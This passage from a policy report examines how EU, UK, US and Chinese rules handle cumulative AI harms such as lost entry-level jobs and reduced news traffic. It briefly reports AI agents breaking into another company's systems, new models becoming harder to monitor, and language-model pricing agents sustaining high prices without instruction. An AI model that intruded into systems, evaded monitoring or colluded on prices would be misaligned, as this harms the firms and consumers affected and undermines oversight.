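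The new heading is in a separate document, and OpenAI still calls the older framework the foundation of its approach. Anthropic likewise says it will use other documents to address any legal requirements that go beyond its policy. A regulator that adds a duty should therefore specify where the company must publish it and who inside the company is responsible for it. Otherwise the duty may end up in a compliance document that the people who decide on releases seldom read.

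## Requiring the largest providers to assess systemic risk

Two EU laws already require large companies to look for harms to society that they might not otherwise look for. The AI Act covers developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) covers the largest online platforms and search engines. Both laws require companies to assess "systemic risk", but they define the term differently from each other and from financial regulators. These definitions largely determine whether any company must examine a fall in entry-level hiring or in visits to news sites.

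### The AI Act's definition

Article 3(65) of the AI Act sets four conditions. A systemic risk is one that:

- is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models
- has a significant impact on the EU market
- has that impact because of the models' reach, or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole
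- can spread at scale across the value chain, from the developer through the companies that build on its model to the people they serve.

The words about reach and society suit cumulative harm well, but harm to society is not enough, because a risk has to meet all four conditions. If AI-drafted claims overloaded the courts, society as a whole would suffer, but a developer could argue that the risk is not specific to the most advanced models because much older ones draft claims just as well.

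Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, to report serious incidents, and to protect the models from cyberattack. Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, and this is the duty that could cover cumulative harm. Its text refers to risks from "general-purpose AI models" in the plural, so a lawyer could argue that each provider has to consider what all such models do together. The plural is a weak basis for that obligation, because statutes often use plurals for convenience and the code of practice that providers can follow mostly refers to "the model".

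### From identifying a risk to accepting it

The code of practice, published in July 2025, offers providers a voluntary way to comply with these duties. A provider that doesn't sign it has to show compliance in some other way. Independent experts drafted the part on systemic risk, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces it with a statement from the people who chaired the drafting. A provider that has signed works through the following steps before it releases a model:

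1. It lists risks that could come from the model and might be systemic, using five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.
2. It examines the nature and sources of each risk on the list. Sources include what the model can do, how it tends to behave and how many businesses and people use it.
3. It decides which of these risks are systemic, then adds four that the code specifies for every provider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
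4. It analyses each risk. The provider writes scenarios, gathers outside information such as market analyses, tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of harm.
5. It compares the result with limits that it has set for itself. These are normally "tiers" of risk, which must be measurable and defined at least partly by the model's capabilities. The provider also has to leave a safety margin.
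6. If it finds the risks acceptable, it may go ahead. If not, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and start again.
7. It explains all this in a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. For its most capable models it must normally update the report at least every six months.

Providers do not apply the third step's test to the four specified risks. A provider has to analyse the risk of biological weapons even if it is sure that its model has no knowledge of biology. The wider list includes economic security, democratic processes, freedom of expression and information, public mental health, the environment and the concentration of power. Providers must draw on these examples when they compile their own list, but can rule out any of them before the analysis begins.

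If a slow harm does reach the analysis, the code allows more flexibility than most company frameworks. A provider may set another kind of limit if tiers don't suit a risk outside the specified four. For economic security, it could set a limit based on use, such as the share of customer complaints that its model settles without an employee. Under the code's recitals, providers should also consider adoption rates when they identify risks. Nothing in the code prevents a provider from assessing how its models affect jobs.

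### Testing job loss against the code

Under the code, a risk outside the specified four counts as systemic only if it has three "essential characteristics", which condense the definition in the Act. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale across the value chain.

The condition that job loss meets most easily is that the risk can spread across the value chain. One developer's model can reach hundreds of insurers through a handful of chatbot companies, and then affect people who apply for work at the insurers' call centres.

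The required link to high-impact capabilities is much harder to establish. Suppose last year's models settle 60 of every 100 complaints without an employee, and a new model at the frontier settles 70. On a strict reading, only the extra ten are specific to the most advanced capabilities. The new model's provider would have to assess a seventh of the automation, and nobody would have to assess the rest. A year later, when other models had caught up, the extra ten would no longer count either. Employment records may take that long to show a fall in hiring, so a model could lose its place at the frontier before anyone had evidence of its effect on jobs.

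A looser reading is possible. If only the most advanced models can do a full day's office work unaided, then all the job losses that follow from that ability are specific to those models, at least until cheaper models can do the same. Job loss from highly capable agents is therefore more likely to count as a systemic risk than job loss from simple chatbots.

The number of providers matters when assessing market impact. Suppose AI reduces entry-level hiring across the EU by 5% and ten providers contribute equally. Few people would call 5% insignificant. But each provider assesses only the risks "stemming from the model" it provides, and the code sets no threshold for significance, so each could conclude in good faith that a 0.5% reduction is too small to count.

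The code also lists six "contributing characteristics" that inform the decision. Job loss has some of them, since it grows with a model's reach and can be hard to reverse. Two others fit it badly. "High velocity" describes harm that can outpace the response, and "asymmetric impact" describes harm that a few actors or events can trigger. Cumulative harms, by contrast, usually build over several years from small contributions by many actors.

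Even a provider that found job loss to be a systemic risk would have trouble reducing it. The safeguards that the code suggests, such as filtering requests or training a model to refuse them, are designed mainly for dangerous uses, and an insurer couldn't use a model that refused to discuss insurance. Gradual release might give workers more time to adjust. If the provider judged the risk unacceptable, it would have to hold back a product that its rivals could replace within months. The easiest way to avoid that is to conclude at the third step that job loss isn't systemic, and most providers will probably do so.

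Providers that leave out economic security must still describe how they decided to do so, because their report to the AI Office must cover the process for identifying risks. The Office could at least compare their reasons.

### The dispute over how much the code should cover

The third draft of the code, published in March 2025, left providers largely free to decide whether to assess risks to fundamental rights and society. Members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act objected, as did several civil-society groups. They argued that a voluntary code could not narrow the definition of systemic risk that legislators had agreed, which includes risks to fundamental rights and society as a whole. The final code partly addressed their objection by requiring providers to consider these risks, though providers don't have to find that any of them is systemic.

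The case for a narrow code starts from the word "specific" in Article 3(65). In their statement, the chairs called this the core of the definition and asked the Commission to enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. They were mainly concerned about how many companies would be affected. They had written the code for about 5 to 15 providers, but the Act presumes that a model is covered if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass that level within a few years. Duties strict enough for the makers of the most dangerous models would then apply to many companies whose models are unremarkable.

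Supporters of a narrow code can also argue that testing before release works better for some risks than for others. A developer can test whether its model gives useful help with making a nerve agent. Whether the model discriminates against job applicants depends partly on how an employer uses it, and other parts of the AI Act already regulate hiring software.

The opposing argument is that the companies using a model often can't see the problem. Employers who share one hiring model, for instance, don't see each other's rejections. The developer is better placed to notice a bias in the model and can correct it once for everybody. Other laws also leave gaps, since a rule on fair hiring doesn't help a person who finds no vacancy to apply for.

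The chairs have a strong case on the wording of the Act, because a test of specificity has to exclude some risks. That doesn't mean the test should exclude every risk to which older models also contribute. A new model can make an existing harm much worse, and a reading that ignored this would give the phrase "society as a whole" very little effect. The AI Office could settle much of the dispute by publishing guidance on when a model's contribution to an existing harm is large enough to count.

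### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. On 24 August, it sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes earlier supervision as very cooperative and takes the requests as a sign that the Office now expects companies to have their documents ready. The Office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other companies' models.

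In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. According to press reports summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

These priorities are sensible, given that AI agents had broken into another company's systems that summer. They also show that the regime gives priority to sudden harms over gradual ones. Providers must report incidents within two to fifteen days. As in California's SB 53, only a specific incident triggers the reporting duty, so a decline in hiring never would.

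Several non-profit groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders to ask for full enforcement. According to Uuk, they point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. For slow harms, the EU would also have to verify usage figures, which outside testers cannot obtain by examining a model.

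### What the Digital Services Act requires

Three articles of the DSA contain most of the systemic-risk procedure for services above its threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), a body of national regulators, describes the procedure in its second yearly report on systemic risk.

Under Article 34, each company must identify, analyse and assess the systemic risks that arise from the design, operation and use of its service. It does so at least once a year, and also before it introduces a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks fall into four groups:

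- illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, including media pluralism
- harm to civic debate, elections and public security
- gender-based violence, and harm to public health, children and people's physical and mental well-being.

Article 35 then requires the company to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. The company must consider how the measures affect fundamental rights, especially freedom of expression. Under Article 37 an independent organisation audits the company's compliance, and within a month the company must report what it has done about the auditor's recommendations. The assessments, audits and follow-up reports all become public.

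The DSA doesn't ask whether a risk is specific to advanced technology. A search engine that used a ten-year-old algorithm would have to assess the same risks as one that used the newest model. The law therefore suits the loss of visits to news sites much better than the AI Act does, and job loss rather worse:

| Harm | AI Act, through the code | Digital Services Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer entry-level jobs | Providers must consider economic security but can conclude that the risk isn't systemic | Not named; a lawyer would have to argue from fundamental rights in general |
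| Fewer visits to news sites | Likely to drop out, because older models can also summarise news | Covered as a risk to media pluralism, but only at services above the user threshold |
| Manipulation of voters with AI | Covered, as one of the four specified risks | Covered, as a risk to elections |

### What the assessments and audits have been worth

The assessments have made companies put specific risks on record. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that most companies treated generative AI as an emerging threat in 2025 but considered it across all kinds of harm a year later. Google added risks related to people using AI while thinking about suicide and to unhealthy relationships with chatbots. Snapchat added the recruitment of children into crime. Most companies now compare their measures with the Commission's guidelines on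 protecting children, which suggests that a common external standard makes the reports more useful.

A company can still describe a risk in a way that shifts responsibility to others. X acknowledged that AI features make it cheaper to produce sexual images of people without their consent, but treated this mostly as a problem of images made with other companies' tools. At the time, the Commission was investigating X's own chatbot, Grok, over such images. X's 2024 assessment had similarly said that risks "interact in complex and novel ways across the online platform ecosystem". This is a fair description of cumulative harm, but as Watolla (2026) points out in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, a company can use it as a reason to expect less of itself.

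The figures companies publish are often hard to interpret. Scott and Jahangir report that TikTok labelled 75.7 million videos as made with AI in the year to March 2026. TikTok did not make clear whether those were all the AI-made videos on the platform, so its labelling could have been thorough or very patchy.

Auditors sometimes disagree with the companies they audit. Pornhub refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected that argument and found Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of children for the second year in a row. This shows that the audit was independent in substance, but the repeated finding also shows that an audit alone doesn't change what a determined company does, and that the Commission has to act on the result.

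In May 2026 the European Commission decided that the marketplace Temu had failed to assess diligently the risk of illegal products on its platform. The European Board for Digital Services describes this as the first decision of its kind under the risk-assessment rules. Now that the Commission has acted against a company for a poor assessment, companies have more reason to take care over their next one.

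Outside reviewers find less progress in the harder areas. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* compares the first two rounds of assessments on civic debate and elections, and concludes that companies consolidated their earlier approach without learning much from it. It recommends that platforms disclose indicators outsiders can check. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) also argues that consistent metrics would make the assessments much stronger.

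The published assessments therefore help show what each company admits, but they are poor evidence of how much harm there is. Scott and Jahangir similarly warn that the documents don't show whether the companies are keeping people safe.

### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot to fall under the DSA's strictest rules. OpenAI had declared about 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation. Euronews (2025) had reported 120.4 million for the six months to September 2025, so the number of users grew by about a third in half a year. Both figures exclude people who use ChatGPT without its search function.

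The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives the services four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027", to meet their new duties, which include assessing systemic risk. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, likewise gives the end of December 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, gives the end of November. That is a month too early and inconsistent with the four months the same article mentions, which run from 31 August to the end of December.

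It is less clear which parts of ChatGPT the duties cover. ChatGPT sometimes searches the web and sometimes answers from what the model learned in training, and the Commission calls it a "hybrid service", as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. Stan (2026) writes in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that the designation covers the part that retrieves information but not the part that talks. Vermeulen and Lemoine are less certain, noting that the decision doesn't appear to separate the functions and that Article 34 requires a company to assess its service together with "related systems", which may well include the chat function.

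The broader reading, which also covers answers from training data, is more workable. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT who is standing in a local election. If it searches the web, the law clearly covers the answer. If it answers from training data, the answer is more likely to be out of date, but on the narrow reading OpenAI wouldn't have to assess it. The person asks the same question in both cases and may not know whether ChatGPT searched the web.

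The narrow reading, which counts only searches, would also distort any measure of the visits publishers lose. An answer given without a search sends nobody to a publisher's site, but it would not be counted. OpenAI could therefore improve its figures by having ChatGPT search less often, even though publishers would lose more readers. The narrow reading still has some merit, because people also use the chat function to write code or plan a holiday, and the DSA was not designed to regulate everything a general-purpose assistant does. The Commission could ask OpenAI to assess requests for public information, whether or not ChatGPT searched the web to answer them.

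Media pluralism is the designation's clearest link to cumulative harm. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI's assessment should cover how ChatGPT chooses and cites its sources, and how this affects publishers' visibility. Google has the same duty for its search engine. From January, two of the companies that most affect how Europeans reach news sites will both have to assess this risk, but each only for its own service.

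### Could the Board's yearly report supply a total?

Under both laws, each provider assesses itself, and neither law plainly requires anybody to combine the results. The closest requirement is Article 35(2) of the DSA, under which the Board, in cooperation with the Commission, must publish a yearly report that identifies and assesses the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks in the EU and its member states, along with the best ways to reduce them.

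The word "assess" is broad enough to include adding up risks across services. The Board may also use sources other than the companies' own documents. In its second report, it considered risks that companies had left out if several independent experts or groups confirmed them. The report drew on material from 25 services, including Google Search, TikTok and Wikipedia, so the Board already collects most of what it would need to start calculating a total.

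So far the Board has mainly compiled what others told it. In its second report, as in its first, the Board declines to call any company's measures "best" or "good" practice, although Article 35(2) calls for best practices. It also does not rank its examples or say whether companies comply. The pages on marketplaces and search engines repeatedly describe what "some providers" mentioned, without counting or naming them. The discussion of freedom of information attributes a loss of varied opinions to excessive removal of content and to online abuse, not to a loss of readers to AI summaries.

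Watolla made similar criticisms of the first edition, published in November 2025, and found that it did not examine how common each risk was across services or countries. Watolla also faults the Board for covering only risks that have already caused harm, but this seems mistaken, because the sentence quoted as evidence means that the report does *not* give an overview of harm that has occurred. The lack of that overview is the more serious limitation for assessing cumulative harm, because a list of possible harms can't be added up, however complete it is.

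The companies' ratings can't be added together either. In the 2024 assessments, as Watolla shows, X rated severity on five levels, Pinterest on four and Snapchat on three, while Google used no scale. Facebook rated the risk from child sexual abuse material at tier 5 before its safeguards and tier 2 after them, while Instagram rated it at tier 4 before and tier 2 after. Even though the same company owns both platforms, adding their ratings wouldn't show how much of this material Europeans encounter.

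Adding up requires a common unit and a common baseline. Agarwal and Sen's American experiment found 0.62 clicks per search when AI summaries were hidden and 0.37 when they were shown. Suppose a search engine shows summaries on 1 billion searches a month in the EU and loses clicks at the same rate. Suppose also that a chatbot handles 300 million searches a month and sends 0.12 clicks to other sites for each one. Measured against a search engine without AI summaries, the losses are:

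- search engine: 1 billion × (0.62 − 0.37) = 250 million visits a month
- chatbot: 300 million × (0.62 − 0.12) = 150 million visits a month.

The total is 400 million. But the chatbot's owner could reasonably say that its users would otherwise have used the search engine as it is now, with summaries. Its loss would then be 300 million × (0.37 − 0.12), or 75 million, and the total would fall to 325 million. An auditor could approve both companies' figures, but the total means little unless they use the same baseline.

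The Commission and the Board could ask for such figures on a standard form. For search services, the form would need only the number of searches in each member state, the share that an AI answered, and the clicks to outside sites with and without AI features. Companies would probably object that these are commercial secrets, but the Board could publish only the totals. With just two large contributors, though, each could work out the other's figure by subtracting its own from the total, so the Board might have to publish a range.

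The total would still omit services with fewer than 45 million users, and the report's schedule would delay it. The second edition appeared in July 2026 and covered the year to mid-February. If the Board keeps to those dates, an assessment that OpenAI files in January 2027 would fall within the period covered by the 2027 report. But the Board works from published versions, so it may not be able to use OpenAI's until 2028.

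### Could the AI Office do it?

The AI Office is better placed to add up the effects of AI models on work. Every provider that has signed the code must give it an unredacted safety framework and a report on each model. The provider may redact the report only where national security law requires it. The report describes how people have used the model and how the provider expects them to use it. The Office can request further information, as it did in August. No other public body in the EU sees such material from all the signatories.

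The Office already combines information for some purposes. Uuk reports that in November it presented a review of technological developments to the Act's Advisory Forum, a body of outside representatives. The review covered models' capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. It could naturally include a section on how much customer-service or clerical work the models now complete, if the Office had comparable data.

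At present it probably doesn't. The code lets each provider express its estimates as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or another suitable format, and it doesn't require any particular figure in the description of use. One provider might report how many businesses it supplies, while another describes a few typical customers. Staffing is another constraint. In 2025 the chairs wrote that the Office had excellent people but too few of them, and that nobody there had the job of following frontier developments and considering what they meant for its work.

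The strongest reason to choose the AI Office is a minor provision of the code. When providers list possible systemic risks, they must take into account relevant information that the Office sends them or publishes. The Office could therefore calculate and publish a total, which every signatory would have to consider in its next assessment. In the earlier example, a provider responsible for half a percentage point of a 5% fall in hiring would have to explain why a risk of that size wasn't systemic when the Office had just told it about the other 4.5 points. This wouldn't force the provider to change anything, and it could still argue that older models caused most of the fall, but it could no longer say it knew only about its own share.

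The AI Office has no clear duty to estimate the combined effects of general-purpose models, and an agency with too few staff will usually put its duties first. A legislature could create that duty by adding a sentence to the Act that requires a yearly estimate. Until then, the Office could try an estimate for a single sector by adding one question to its next request for information. It would also need a partner to match the providers' figures on automated work with the jobs data that national statistical offices hold, because neither the Office nor the Board collects hiring records.

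## Setting rules for the total effect

An estimate of AI's combined effect is of little use unless somebody can act on it. A rule for the total effect has to bind every contributor at once, charge for each unit of harm, ration the activity, or regulate a supplier that the contributors share. Governments have tried most of these approaches, but seldom on AI.

| Instrument | What someone must measure | Who pays | Easiest way round it | Where governments have tried it |
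| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra capital for every bank | Debt and likely losses across the system | Banks, and borrowers if loans cost more | Lend through firms that aren't banks | Britain and many other countries |
| Rule on a shared supplier | Whose data the supplier pools, and how many rivals use it | The supplier and its customers | Coordinate through another tool | US rental housing |
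| Marks on AI-made content | How much AI content still carries a mark when people see it | Developers, publishers and platforms | Strip the mark or use an unmarked model | EU, China |
| Levy on automation | Harm per unit, and the number of units | Firms that use AI, then their customers or owners | Relabel the work or run it abroad | No full version |
| Payments to publishers | Use of their work, or visits lost | Search and AI companies | Stop showing news | Australia, Canada |
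| Cap on use | The total, and how much is tolerable | Anyone left without a permit | Split one user into several | New York ride-hailing, US research grants |
| Required variety of suppliers | Whether systems fail together | Firms that run a second system | Buy two products built on one model | Only in part, in European finance |

### Sound banks in an unsound system

Until the financial crisis of 2008, regulators mostly checked whether each bank was sound on its own. A bank that had lost money could make itself safer by lending less and selling assets. When many banks did this at once, asset prices fell, borrowers couldn't refinance, and everyone's losses grew. Regulators responded with macroprudential regulation, which aims to keep the whole financial system stable. In finance, "systemic risk" means a threat to that system.

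One of the main tools is the countercyclical capital buffer, an extra layer of capital that regulators require of every bank and can raise in good times and lower in bad ones. Capital is the shareholders' money in a bank, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything.

In a simplified example, a bank has £100 billion of loans and must hold capital equal to at least 10% of them. It loses £2 billion in a recession. If it held only the minimum, it now has £8 billion, enough to support £80 billion of loans, so it must cut lending by about a fifth or find new shareholders in the middle of a recession. With a 2% buffer, it would have started with £12 billion and would still have £10 billion. The regulator could then set the buffer to zero, and the bank could go on lending £100 billion. If the regulator left the buffer at 2%, the same £10 billion would support only about £83 billion of loans,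 so the bank needs the regulator to release the buffer to avoid a large cut in lending.

In Britain, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee sets the rate. It cut the buffer from 1% to zero in March 2020, as the pandemic arrived, and later rebuilt it. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) explains why the Committee then kept the rate at 2%, although war in the Middle East had raised global risks. Household and company debt was low, banks had plenty of capital, and there was no sign that they were restricting loans to protect it. The rate was still 2% in November, according to Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026)

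International rules also offer a formula, based on how far lending, relative to national income, has risen above its long-run trend. For years after 2008 the formula would have given Britain a buffer of zero, and the Committee relied on judgement instead. An automatic trigger for AI harms could have similar problems, especially since automated work is far harder to count than bank lending.

The buffer covers only banks, so it may push lending and investment elsewhere. According to the Bank of England, the assets of private markets, where funds lend to or invest in companies directly, grew from about $3 trillion in 2008 to about $18 trillion in 2025. Tighter rules on banks were probably one of several causes of this growth. A duty that applied only to large AI developers might likewise push work towards small ones.

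A regulator of AI could still copy the basic arrangement, in which one body monitors the whole system, sets one rate for everybody and can change it without a new law. The capital buffer's function would be harder to copy, because capital absorbs financial losses whatever their cause, but a company could hold no similar reserve against a shortage of entry-level jobs.

### How financial regulators watch for AI

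Could AI make sound firms behave as the banks did? The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) draws on 28 replies to a survey of the financial authorities whose work the Board (FSB) coordinates. Most of them collected data on how many firms use AI. Fewer than half did so every year, none did so more often, and only a few gathered anything on whether AI makes firms act alike. No direct measure of that exists, so the FSB suggests stand-ins:

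- For shared models, authorities can count how many institutions use each popular pre-trained model or dataset.
- For dependence on a few suppliers, they can keep a register of critical AI services and count how many rely on one supplier or on closely connected ones.
- For herding, in which firms buy or sell together, they can test whether prices move together more where AI use is high, and record how far systems trade without a person.

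Even the simple counts can mislead. Some firms call a bought-in model they have adapted "third-party" and others call it "internally developed", so two banks with the same underlying model may look independent. The herding tests are even harder to interpret, because a shock such as a rise in oil prices makes firms sell together with or without AI. The FSB mentions a working paper that tried to get around this problem by studying trading during ChatGPT outages, and found links with trading volume and price swings. In 2025 the FSB still saw little evidence that AI had made markets move together.

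The Bank of England's view shifted during 2026. In March, its Committee found little sign that firms were using advanced AI for lending, insurance or trading decisions, partly because the firms thought it too unpredictable. It expected the risk to grow, perhaps quickly. It also gave the standard economic reason for a rule, that a firm deciding whether to deploy AI agents may ignore the cost to others of more payment fraud or sharper price swings.

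By October, 46% of firms that answered a joint survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority had agents that could act within set restrictions, and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). In November the Committee judged that agents' role in the most important financial functions was still limited, but warned that they could speed up withdrawals of deposits and sales of investments even if each agent worked as intended. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) adds that AI is deepening links between firms through common technologies and providers.

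A small example shows why no single firm would notice the problem. Ten funds each hold £1 billion of the same bond, and each has an agent that sells a tenth of its holding after a sharp fall in price. Buyers can absorb £300 million a day without a further fall, so every fund's risk manager can truthfully report that a sale of £100 million is easy to place. But together the agents sell £1 billion, the price drops again, and they sell more. Giving each agent a different model wouldn't help if all ten kept the same selling rule.

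The Bank is studying this in simulations. In April it told Parliament that its tests would focus on herding, and rejected a committee's complaint that it was waiting to see what happened (Reuters, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, 2026). In Project Logos, which it runs with the Bank for International Settlements, AI agents manage portfolios in an artificial market. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Committee, has warned that trading agents might also collude (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026).

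In June the Bank of England's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, signalled that AI agents might need rules of their own (Seers covered the speech in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*). The Bank had for years called existing rules sufficient. One option is a market-wide circuit breaker or "kill switch" to halt trading if faulty AI threatens the system, according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. A circuit breaker acts on the combined effect of all trading and needs only a price to trigger it, but it can backfire. China withdrew one in January 2016 after four trading days, during which it had halted the market twice. Many observers thought that traders had rushed to sell before the next halt.

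International measures so far are voluntary and addressed to individual firms. In October 2026 the FSB published twelve recommended practices, which DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists. The last is for firms to manage their dependence on outside AI suppliers, including concentration in the supply chain. GFMA (2026), a trade association for the financial industry, had urged the FSB not to let such practices turn into prescriptive rules. Following all twelve would make a fund safer, but the ten funds in the example could follow them and still crash the bond. Finance began looking for cumulative harm from AI earlier than other sectors did, but it still has no rule that limits that harm.

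### RealPage and the landlords who never had to meet

American regulators went further against software that recommends rents. RealPage, a Texas company, sold it to landlords who competed for the same tenants. The landlords supplied private data, such as the rents on signed leases and the number of empty apartments, which the software pooled and used to recommend a rent for each apartment, often daily. Landlords could set it to accept some recommendations automatically. The US Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and put the company's share of the market for such software at about 80%.

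A landlord with ten empty apartments would normally cut the rent to attract tenants before neighbouring landlords did. If the neighbours use software that recommends keeping rents high, she loses few tenants by keeping hers high too. RealPage, which sells rent-setting software, responded to this criticism by saying that its software also recommended reductions and that landlords often ignored its recommendations.

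The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found that buildings using pricing software raised rents faster in booms and cut them faster in slumps, as good pricing would. But they also found that the pattern of rents fitted coordination between landlords better than competition, and they put the extra cost at about $25 a month per apartment. In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated $70 a month, or $3.8 billion in total for 2023. Both figures depend on a model of what rents would have been under competition, and the nearly threefold gap between them suggests how much the choice of model matters.

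US competition law forbids rivals to agree on prices. Whether a landlord has done anything wrong is much less clear if she buys a popular pricing product, never speaks to another landlord and remains free to reject its advice. An enforcer who pursued landlords one by one would have to prove an agreement each time. The Justice Department sued several of the largest landlords as well as RealPage, but suing thousands of smaller ones would have been impractical. RealPage pooled the landlords' private data, so a change to its software would change the advice to every customer at once.

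The settlement announced in November 2025 does roughly that. RealPage agreed to stop using rivals' private data when it calculates rents. It may train its models on such data only if the data is at least 12 months old, and may not model local effects for areas smaller than a state. It must also remove or redesign features that limited rent reductions, and accept a court-appointed monitor. It paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing.

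In October 2025, New York and California passed laws restricting pricing algorithms. New York's law covers only housing. It bars anyone from running or licensing software that collects data from two or more landlords and recommends rents to them, and it treats a landlord who knowingly or recklessly relies on such software as having colluded. The law makes no exception for public data, and RealPage sued, arguing that this violated its freedom of speech. California's AB 325 covers every industry but prohibits less conduct. It forbids using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing another business into adopting the algorithm's prices.

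All these rules depend on a shared supplier. Landlords could instead each ask a general-purpose chatbot for advice based on public listings, and a settlement would then have no pooled data to remove. In experiments by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, pricing agents built on language models kept prices above the competitive level in a simulated market without being told to collude. A rule on the supplier would suit a hiring vendor that screens applicants for 156 employers, but it would do little about thirty separate search products.

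### Duties that bind everybody

Where no single supplier matters most, a legislature can give every contributor the same duty. The clearest AI example is marking AI-made content. If only one developer in ten marks its videos, it achieves little, because people who want to deceive will use the other nine.

*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, explains Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026. Developers must ensure that people know when they are talking to an AI system, and must put machine-readable marks in the text, images, audio and video their systems generate. Deployers must visibly disclose deepfakes and AI-written text on matters of public interest, though the text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is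 higher. Developers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks.

More than 180 organisations have signed a code of practice on how to comply. OpenAI, a signatory, had extended its marking to audio by August but still described marking text as a future step. Marking is weakest for text, because a light rewrite can remove a statistical watermark. Enforcement depends partly on national authorities, and by March only eight of the 27 member states had named the contact point that the Act requires.

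China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, give platforms a larger role than the EU's rules do. Developers must add a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must check each upload and tell viewers that it is AI-made if it has the hidden label. If it doesn't, they must describe it as possibly AI-made when the uploader says it is, or as suspected AI-made when the uploader doesn't but the platform detects traces of AI. The rules also forbid removing or forging labels. The EU leaves more to the developer and the publisher, so a label can disappear between them with nobody clearly at fault.

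Marking AI content might do harm if only some of it carries a mark. If 90 of every 100 AI-made videos come from systems that add marks, and reposting strips the marks from a third of those, viewers see 60 marked videos and 40 unmarked ones. Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that when some false headlines carried a warning, people were more likely to believe the false ones without it. Regulators should therefore do more than count the companies that comply. They should measure what share of AI content still has a mark when it reaches a sample of viewers, and test whether those viewers judge the unmarked videos better or worse than before.

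### A corrective levy, and what happens when the estimate is wrong

A corrective levy charges each contributor for the harm it causes others but lets it decide how much of the activity to do. With the earlier figures, each of the ten firms in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's layoff model automates 66.5% of its tasks, although 35% would be best for them jointly. Each automated task removes 35 cents of demand, of which 31.5 cents (35 × 9/10) falls on the other nine firms. A levy of 31.5 cents per automated task makes each firm pay for the loss it causes the others, and it then automates 35%.

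The 35-cent figure is based on dismissed workers replacing 30% of their lost pay. If they replace 80%, each automated task removes only 10 cents of demand (0.5 × 0.2 × $1). The right levy is then 9 cents, and the right level of automation is 60%. An agency that had already set the levy at 31.5 cents would limit automation to 37.5%.

The table gives the firms' joint gain from automation, in cents per task in the sector, if the government returns the revenue to them as a group:

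| Demand lost per automated task | No levy | Levy of 9 cents | Levy of 31.5 cents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35 cents | 1.2 | 3.6 | 6.1 |
| 10 cents | 17.6 | 18.0 | 15.5 |

If the agency overestimates the harm this badly, the firms are worse off than with no levy at all. The low levy helps in both cases, though it leaves much of the possible gain unclaimed when the harm is large. In this model, any levy less than twice the right size is better than none. That is a good reason to start low and raise the rate as evidence arrives, especially when nobody yet knows how much of the fall in young workers' hiring AI has caused. (The figures count only the firms' profits. Including the workers' lost pay would justify a higher levy, and including lower prices for customers a lower one.)

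### Should governments tax automation?

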